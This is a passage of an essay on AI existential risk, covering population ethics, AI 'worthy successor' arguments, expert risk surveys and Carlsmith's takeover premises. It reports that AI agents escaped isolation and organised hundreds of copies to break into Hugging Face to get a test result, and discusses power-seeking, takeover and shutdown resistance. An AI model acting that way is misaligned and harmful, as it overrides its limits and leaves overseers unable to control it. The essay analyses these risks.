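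On a middle view, possible people count for something, but less than people who exist anyway. *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*, an essay written as a dialogue, compares preventing 10,000 early deaths with reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. The future could be so large that the second choice would help an expected 100 million possible people. It would also save an expected 83 people alive today.

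If possible people count for nothing, preventing the 10,000 deaths is far better. If a possible life counts for a thousandth of an existing one, reducing the risk of extinction is about ten times better. The two choices are equally good if it counts for roughly a ten-thousandth. So the middle position tends to support Parfit's view, unless possible people are given almost no weight or the future is much smaller. Nobody can measure such a tiny change in the risk of extinction, though.

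Parfit's main objection to person-affecting views was what he called the *non-identity problem*. Large policies change who meets whom and when people have children, so after a few generations different people exist. A reckless energy policy might cause a catastrophe in the far future, but the people it killed would never have been born under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the reckless policy wasn't worse for any of them.

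A strict person-affecting view makes it hard to object to value lock-in, just as it makes it hard to object to extinction. If AI systems imposed a dreary world order in 2050, hardly anybody alive in 2200 would have existed without it. On this view, the order could be wrong because of what it did to people in 2050, but it is hard to explain what would be wrong with the next million years.

Parfit concluded that we need a principle about how many lives there are and how good they are, whoever lives them. The simplest one, adding up happiness, implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than many billions of people with wonderful lives. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. On this principle, a vast AI-run empire of such lives could be better than a small, flourishing human civilisation. Parfit looked for a theory that avoided all these results and admitted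 that he hadn't found one.

Many people also believe that it's wrong to create a miserable child, but not wrong to choose not to create a happy one. If that is all that matters about future people, miserable people make the future worse but happy people don't make it better. Once everyone now alive had died peacefully, an empty world would then be better than any world with some misery in it.

Antinatalists go further. They think it is wrong to have children, even, as Roberts explains, when the children would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. The best-known antinatalist, David Benatar, argues that the absence of pain is good, while the absence of pleasure isn't bad if nobody exists to miss it. He would like humanity to die out by having no children, but he rejects killing people to achieve this. He could therefore think it monstrous for an AI to exterminate everyone and still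 consider the empty world an improvement.

### When a bad order would be worse than none

Bostrom, and Toby Ord in his book *The Precipice* (2020), count both extinction and an unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes because humanity would lose its potential in either case. This grouping is natural for someone who agrees with Parfit. On a strict person-affecting view, the two have much less in common, since extinction kills everyone alive and a dystopia may kill nobody.

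Bostrom's *Maxipok* principle recommends maximising the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. It treats two outcomes in the same category alike, even though they may not be equally bad. In *Against Maxipok* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi object that the principle ignores large differences between the futures that count as OK.

In their example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons might wipe out humanity. A strong world government could reduce the risk from 1 percent to zero, but it would lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5 percent less valuable. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice. But if humanity's survival without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5 percent.

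This calculation leaves out the people alive today. A 1 percent risk of extinction means an expected 83 million deaths among them, which could be a good reason to accept the government. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a few exceptions don't refute it. Another thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in.

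The world government in the example is far better than extinction. An order would be worse than extinction only if it made the future as a whole worse than no future at all. MacAskill and Assadi think this is possible. They say there may be a limit to how good a world can get, but there is almost certainly no limit to how bad it can get, because it could always contain more awful things.

Most people could be glad to be alive even in a world that some would judge worse than extinction. Suppose nine people in every ten have lives worth 10 points each, and the tenth suffers so badly that his life is worth −100, so the total for the ten is −10. A utilitarian who accepted these numbers would prefer an empty world. Someone who doesn't add up happiness might also prefer it, because they think it wrong to keep a society going at the tenth person's expense. The other nine would have a strong objection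 to dying for his sake, especially if anybody could free him instead.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that the future would contain many lives not worth living, because people could end their own. He did worry that somebody might inflict suffering deliberately, as a threat against people who care. But a regime that nobody can overthrow might be able to stop people from killing themselves. Animals can't choose to end their lives, and digital minds might have no way to switch themselves off.

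During the Cold War, people argued about whether it was better to be "red or dead", that is, to live under Soviet domination or die in a nuclear war. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) thought the comparison was too narrow because it ignored the effects of nuclear war on future generations. Soviet rule over Eastern Europe ended within five years of his article, so anyone who had chosen death to escape it would have given up everything that came afterwards.

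An order has to be extremely stable to rule this out. If it had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each century, it would be more likely than not to collapse within 7,000 years, which is a very short time on Parfit's scale. For anyone who cares about the long future, survival under the wrong values is therefore usually better than extinction, provided life is bearable in the meantime and escape remains possible. AI is troubling here because it might make escape impossible.

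### Multiplying survival by quality

Most of the disappointing futures people worry about would be better than nothing but much worse than they could have been. William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that preventing these may matter as much as preventing extinction. His series of essays, two of them co-written with Fin Moorhouse, estimates the value of the future by multiplying two numbers:

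value of the future = S × F

S is the chance that humanity survives this century, where survival means avoiding extinction and anything else that would leave the future worth about zero. F is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill's estimates are close to 80 percent for S and 10 percent for F. The table shows what various changes would achieve.

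| Change | Survival (S) | Quality (F) | Value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| Survival rises by one point | 81% | 10% | 8.1% | 0.1 |
| Quality rises by one point | 80% | 11% | 8.8% | 0.8 |
| Survival becomes certain | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 |
| Quality rises by two and a half points | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 2 |
| Quality becomes perfect | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 |

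A one-percentage-point gain in quality is worth eight times as much as a one-percentage-point gain in survival. Raising quality from 10 percent to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every threat to survival, and raising it to 100 percent would do 36 times as much.

The factor of eight is 80 divided by 10, so it depends on where we set the top of the scale. Someone who thinks a peaceful, free and happy society would be 90 percent as good as possible would put F much higher. If F were 90 percent, an extra point of survival would be worth 0.9 and an extra point of quality 0.8. The argument for quality therefore rests mostly on the claim that even a lovely future would probably waste most of its potential. Moorhouse and MacAskill's case for that claim depends on disputed ideas about value.

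The model also assumes that the future is good on the whole. If F were −10 percent, raising the chance of survival would make things worse. Moorhouse says in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring. A reader in the thread expected our descendants to differ from us so much that the future should be neutral on average. F would then be zero, and raising the chance of survival would not change the product.

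The table also leaves out people alive today. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, sets aside whatever happens before 2100. MacAskill accepts that we have special obligations to people in the present, and that these generally favour work on survival. For example, a parent who wants her children to live has a reason to prevent extinction that isn't in the table.

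Simple multiplication can also overstate the value of rescuing humanity. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 percent. A badly run one has a 38 percent risk and a future worth 1 percent. On average, the risk is 20 percent and the future is worth 10 percent, as in the table. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that the world is badly run is 95 percent. The future they save is worth only 1.9 percent on average, about a fifth of what the table implies.

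MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that the correlation could go the other way. If capable AI turns out to need very little power, it could become dangerous sooner, but the same efficiency would make a much better future possible. A world that narrowly avoided a takeover might then have better prospects than most.

MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that the quality of the future may be harder to improve than the odds of survival. A single country can stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, but deciding what rights digital minds should have may require most of the world to agree. Forethought guesses that work on quality is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel out. The claim about neglect is plausible, because there is far more demand for preventing extinction than for dividing distant star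 systems fairly. At the US government's usual figure of about $10 million per life, avoiding even a 0.1 percentage point risk of everyone in the country dying would be worth more than $1 trillion to Americans.

The numbers are a good reason to work on both problems. They can't show that survival under the wrong values is as bad as extinction, because in the model a poor future is always worth more than none.

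### Could AI be a worthy heir?

Some people think humanity could disappear without losing the future, because AI would inherit it. Moravec hoped for something like this in the 1980s. A more recent advocate is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued in four steps that AI or technologically enhanced people will inevitably succeed us:

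1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

The argument is less certain than Sutton makes it sound. Rival countries signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so restraint is possible without a world government. Even if succession were inevitable, it might still be a disaster.

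Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming the change from life that copies itself to minds that design other minds. He sees it as one of the great stages in the history of the universe. He says we can choose to regard AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them. His talk abstract *The future of AI* recommends meeting the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He is also open to change because he thinks the world is in a pretty bad state. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argues that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

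Patel replied that kinship isn't enough. The Nazis were human, and we would still be alarmed if we learned that the next generation would be Nazis. Someone who hated the tsar in 1900 had good reason to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted before joining them. Parents don't plan their children's careers, but they try to raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, and Patel thought we should do the same for AI.

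Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's way, and pointed out that most people have never had much influence over nation states or atom bombs. But he agreed that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his fourth step, since beings that gain power because they are more intelligent don't need anyone's permission.

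The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella sets a higher standard with his idea of a "worthy successor". In a Wired report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium on the idea where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected that AI could be "just a tool for us". Faggella told him most people in the room disagreed.

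A utilitarian would consider a successor worthy only if it had experiences, because machines that felt nothing would add no happiness to the universe, however much they built. People who value science and art for their own sake might be less strict, though it's debatable whether a proof is an achievement if nobody understands it. We also have no reliable way to check whether a machine has experiences. Language models learned to talk about feelings from human writing, so they could do it equally well whether or not they had any.

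The successor's aims matter too. A paperclip maximiser might feel ecstasy every time it finished a paperclip. A utilitarian would have to count that pleasure in its favour, but hardly anyone else would consider it a worthy successor to humanity.

How the successors came to power would matter most to someone who holds a person-affecting view. The table compares four ways humanity might end.

| How humanity ends | If only harm to people counts | If total happiness counts | If art, science and justice count |
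|---|---|---|---|
| AI without feelings kills everyone | Terrible | Terrible | Terrible, unless the AI's own work has value |
| Happy, wise AI kills everyone | Just as terrible | Possibly better than survival | A crime, but the AI may carry on our work |
| People freely have no children and leave the world to happy, wise AI | Not bad | Possibly better than survival | Perhaps little loss |
| People freely have no children and leave no heirs | Not bad | Terrible | Terrible |

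The second row is a problem for anyone who only adds up happiness, because that view could justify killing everybody to make room for happier machines. It's also doubtful that an AI that did this would be wise. Sutton requires change to be voluntary, which rules out the second row and leaves the third as the best case for successors.

Some people would reject even the third row. A father doesn't want to exchange his daughter for a cleverer and happier child, and many people feel the same about humanity. Sutton calls it entitlement to believe that things should always go well for us because we were here first. But people can want their own community to continue without claiming a right to rule the universe, and truly wise successors would presumably leave room for that community.

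Even someone who wants machines to succeed humanity has reason to wait. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that today's machines would feel nothing, and that another century of research would settle the question. A century is a ten-millionth of Parfit's billion years, so the delay would lose almost nothing, while handing over the world now would carry a 10 percent chance of losing all the happiness at stake. Waiting would be the worse choice only if the extra century brought more than a 10 percent risk of losing the future in some other way.

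## How likely do experts think these outcomes are?

Whether it is worth waiting depends partly on how likely a disaster is, and people have surveyed experts to find out. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the best-known series of surveys since 2016. Its main question is about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Newspapers often report expert surveys as giving the chance that AI will kill everyone, but most of them don't measure that.

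Suppose one researcher puts extinction at 9 percent and disempowerment without extinction at 1 percent, and a colleague reverses these numbers. Both will answer 10 percent when asked for the chance of either outcome, although the first thinks extinction is nine times as likely as the second does.

### What AI researchers answer

In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers gave probabilities for five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The later figures in this table come from a more specific question about extinction or disempowerment, which only some respondents received.

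| Survey taken in | Respondents | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | not given |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% |

AI Impacts published the last of these, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. It appeared during that autumn's alarm about AI, but the researchers had answered the survey 19 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

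The median doubled between the last two surveys, while the mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a few of them change their minds. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers in 2023 put the chance at 10 percent or more, depending on the wording of the question. In the later survey the figure was 51 percent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Opinion probably shifted a little, but much less than the doubled median suggests.

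A median also doesn't show how widely the answers vary. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers in the latest survey said 1 percent or less and a quarter said 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm. This could happen if worried researchers were keener to take part. Grace answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the result, but it doesn't show what the 85 percent who never replied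 would have said. About 90 percent didn't reply to the latest survey, which Portfolio says probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies because they now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its participants.

I find the researchers' inconsistency more worrying. They gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, they gave 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a gap of more than 69 years in the previous survey. If a change of wording can move a date by half a century, the difference between a 5 percent risk and a 10 percent risk doesn't mean much.

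Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question before the event began. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about AI than most.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts survey question. Their estimate matches the latest human median, but this adds little evidence because models learn from human writing, including a great deal about these surveys.

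### Specialists against superforecasters

People who understand how AI works may still be bad at predicting its effects on the world, so the Forecasting Research Institute brought AI specialists together with *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results were published in 2023, the participants spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. They estimated the risk of extinction separately from the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

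| Outcome by 2100 | Median AI specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists thought a catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction. The tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, so its extinction estimates include some futures in which humanity might recover. The two groups' extinction estimates differed by a factor of about eight, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

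Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that are settled within a year or two, such as who will win an election. It isn't clear that their skill extends to forecasts about the rest of the century. Both groups did badly on an early test. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. People who expect slow AI progress will also tend to expect less danger from AI this century, so this is some reason to think the superforecasters' risk figures were too low. However, a forecaster who was wrong about the mathematics contest could still be right about the risk to human survival.

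### Carlsmith's multiplication

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith gave a probability to each of his six premises about the years up to 2070. The next table shows his figures and how the overall probability changes if the first five are each ten percentage points lower or higher. The sixth stays at 95 percent because adding ten points would take it above 100 percent.

| Premise | Carlsmith in 2021 | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
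|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that plans and acts is possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until humanity is disempowered | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
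| All six | 5.1% | 1.8% | 12.0% |

Few people could justify choosing 40 percent rather than 30 or 50 for a premise like the third, yet small changes of this kind move the result from under 2 percent to 12 percent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent, which he could have done without changing his mind much about any single premise.

Yudkowsky thinks this method tends to give answers that are too low, and calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the journalist Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump an even chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2 percent, but Trump cleared all six. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. People find it hard to take this into account in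 advance. They are also reluctant to say 98 percent about anything, and multiplying six cautious estimates gives a very small number.

The criticism applies particularly to Carlsmith's fifth premise. If the first four are true, people have already built powerful systems that seek power on a large scale, and have failed to prevent it. That should make us more doubtful that they would stop the next stage. Carlsmith tried to account for the earlier premises, but nobody can check how well he did.

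Carlsmith's 5.1 percent also covers only one route to disaster, an AI takeover. Including gradual displacement by AI that does what its users ask, or a permanent dictatorship whose AI obeys the dictator, would raise the total. The chance of extinction from a takeover would be lower than 5.1 percent if some takeovers left survivors. If a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, it would be about 1.3 percent.

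Even so, the six numbers are more useful than a single one, because two people whose overall estimates are 1 percent and 20 percent can compare their lists and may find that they disagree only about how hard alignment is.

### The numbers of autumn 2026

Most of the estimates that made headlines in autumn 2026 were single numbers, and some had no number. Coxon's post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, contains no percentage. Hubinger gave one, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports it as a chance over the next ten years. The opening summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) combines his figure with Coxon's deadline to get a 10 percent chance "this decade", which shortens Hubinger's forecast by six years.

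Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss in an interview described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Alex Turner, who led the 2021 work on the power-seeking theorem, gave his estimate at a conference in India. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that he called it intuitive. Axios reported Hinton's figure.

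| Who | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | No figure; it "could" happen |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Paul Christiano | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | No figure; a "meaningful risk" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | "Doom", without a definition | None given | 10–20% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
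| Neel Nanda | Extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Alex Turner | Extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation | None given | About one in three |

This column has no meaningful average, because the rows describe different events over different periods. The missing time spans matter because, if the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10 percent chance in ten years would become more than 50 percent by 2100. Someone who means 10 percent by 2100 is therefore far more optimistic than Hubinger, who means 10 percent in ten years.

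As reported, none of these estimates comes with a condition either. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 20 percent if companies keep racing and zero if governments stop them, and that the two cases are equally likely. One might still report 20 percent, assuming the race continues, while the other reports 10 percent, the average across both cases. A reader who commented on Hanania's essay argues that some low forecasts surely assume that governments will regulate AI, so it would be a mistake to use them as an argument against regulation.

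These people aren't a representative sample of the field. Palisade Research, the non-profit that interviewed Irving and Nanda, acknowledges that it found participants through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Others quoted by Axios range from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, to Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

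Some sceptics suspect that warnings about AI ending the world are marketing. Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) reports their objection that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expected to sell shares, and that a product that might end the world sounds powerful. This would explain a chief executive's warning better than Coxon's, since he resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. But a sincere forecast can still be wrong, and Hinton himself has said that anybody who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess".

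### Is there anything to base a number on?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on these numbers. In a 2024 essay, they examined the ways to justify a probability estimate. One is to use a *reference class*, a group of similar past cases. An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down from the record of similar houses, but there is no reference class for human extinction by AI. Another way is to use theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, though they have never seen it happen, from craters, orbits and well-tested physics. No comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates made this way to be feelings expressed as numbers.

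We also can't find out later who was right. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to check, and if it survives, that will be only weak evidence for the lower forecasts. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction this century at 1 percent and another at 10 percent. They give survival a 99 percent and a 90 percent chance, so survival would favour the first forecast by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

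Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Australia, goes further than these critics, telling AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, so that they don't resemble religious arguments. Coxon's claim that AI *could* kill everyone by 2030 fails her test, because nothing that happens by then could refute it. But researchers can test many of the steps behind the claim, such as whether models resist shutdown when the instructions are clear, or whether an agent can run a laboratory without help. The results should change people's estimates.

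Grace accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the survey answers aren't reliable forecasts, but she gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. First, people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the surveys show that this is false. Second, policy rests on guesses about the future even when nobody writes them down. For example, a government that does nothing because the probability is unknown is acting as if it were low.

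I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are imprecise, and Grace is right that they can still guide some decisions. It would be foolish to write a law that applies at a 10 percent risk but not at 5. But outside inspections of the most powerful systems would be worth having whether the risk is 1 percent or 30. The decision to take very costly measures, such as banning advanced AI for decades, would depend on the size of the risk, and we don't have a good estimate of it.

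### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, rather than something like a separate species, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They think its effects could still be large, but that it will spread through the economy only as fast as organisations can change. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. This gradual spread would give people time to notice accidents and write rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control through ordinary methods, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what each system may do.

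The attack on Hugging Face is evidence partly for and partly against this view. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks and resumed under tighter controls, much as engineers respond to a boiler explosion. But the AI had organised hundreds of copies of itself to break into another company, which ordinary technology doesn't do, and the usual method of isolating the agents failed. The incident weakens the claim that existing precautions are enough more than the claim that AI will change the economy slowly. It also doesn't supply the missing reference class, because although a company can start counting how often its agents escape from tests, nobody knows how often such an escape would lead to extinction.

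### What hadn't happened by 2025

Another argument against the high estimates is that early signs of the disaster are missing. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) says the extinction argument requires sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. He found no case of any of these between 2023 and 2025, and argues that after sixty years of waiting we should become more sceptical.

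On self-improvement, he is still mostly right. Some systems can propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at improving themselves. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) explains that this doesn't by itself show that general intelligence is accelerating in a self-sustaining way. His evidence that progress is slowing is weaker. He shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose about fivefold. But no model can score above 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as the best models approach full marks.

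The "none observed" assessment for *strategic awareness* is now the most outdated. The agents that attacked Hugging Face planned for days, although their only goal was to get a test result.

Nobody has seen lethal misalignment that can't be fixed. El Louadi takes this as evidence of safety, but its strength depends on whether we would have seen such misalignment by now if the danger were real. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it only from machines far more capable than any that existed in 2025, so its absence is roughly what they would have predicted. That absence doesn't support their view either, since people who expect no disaster predicted the same.

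Researchers disagree about which of these thresholds AI has crossed. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2 percent said that AI able to improve itself repeatedly with little human help already exists, while 35 percent thought it was between three and 25 years away. About 30 percent found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. This is one of the few polls taken since the summer's attack, but it is small, and "major risk" could mean almost anything.

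### Nobody has measured value drift

None of these surveys gives a probability for value drift. The closest are the AI Impacts surveys, which ask researchers how much concern each of a list of scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. For the latest survey, Portfolio gives the shares who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

| Scenario | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% |
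| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups, authoritarian control or greater inequality | 69–72% for each |
| A powerful AI with wrongly set goals | 46% |

The last row sounds like value drift, but an AI with the wrong goals could also be a paperclip maximiser that kills everyone. Authoritarian control could last a few years or become permanent. Levels of concern also aren't estimates of probability. A researcher may worry more about false information than about an AI with the wrong goals because it is already happening, because it is more likely, or because she thinks she can do something about it. Portfolio also describes another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with a median of 10 percent, because researchers can take a risk seriously and still worry more about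 something else.

So these surveys can't show whether value drift is more or less likely than extinction. The headline figure includes some value drift, because a permanent order run by AI on distorted values would count as severe disempowerment. Newspapers that report 10 percent as the chance of extinction are therefore counting some value drift as extinction. The figure excludes milder cases, in which people keep some power to correct the AI.

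AI Impacts or someone else could fix this fairly easily by asking researchers to divide 100 percent among four futures that don't overlap: nobody survives; people survive but have permanently lost control; people are nominally in charge of systems that act on distorted values, and could still change them; people keep control and the systems mostly do what they would endorse. The answers would still be guesses, with the problems of wording and participation described above, but they would distinguish researchers who expect everyone to die from those who expect everyone to live under bad rules.
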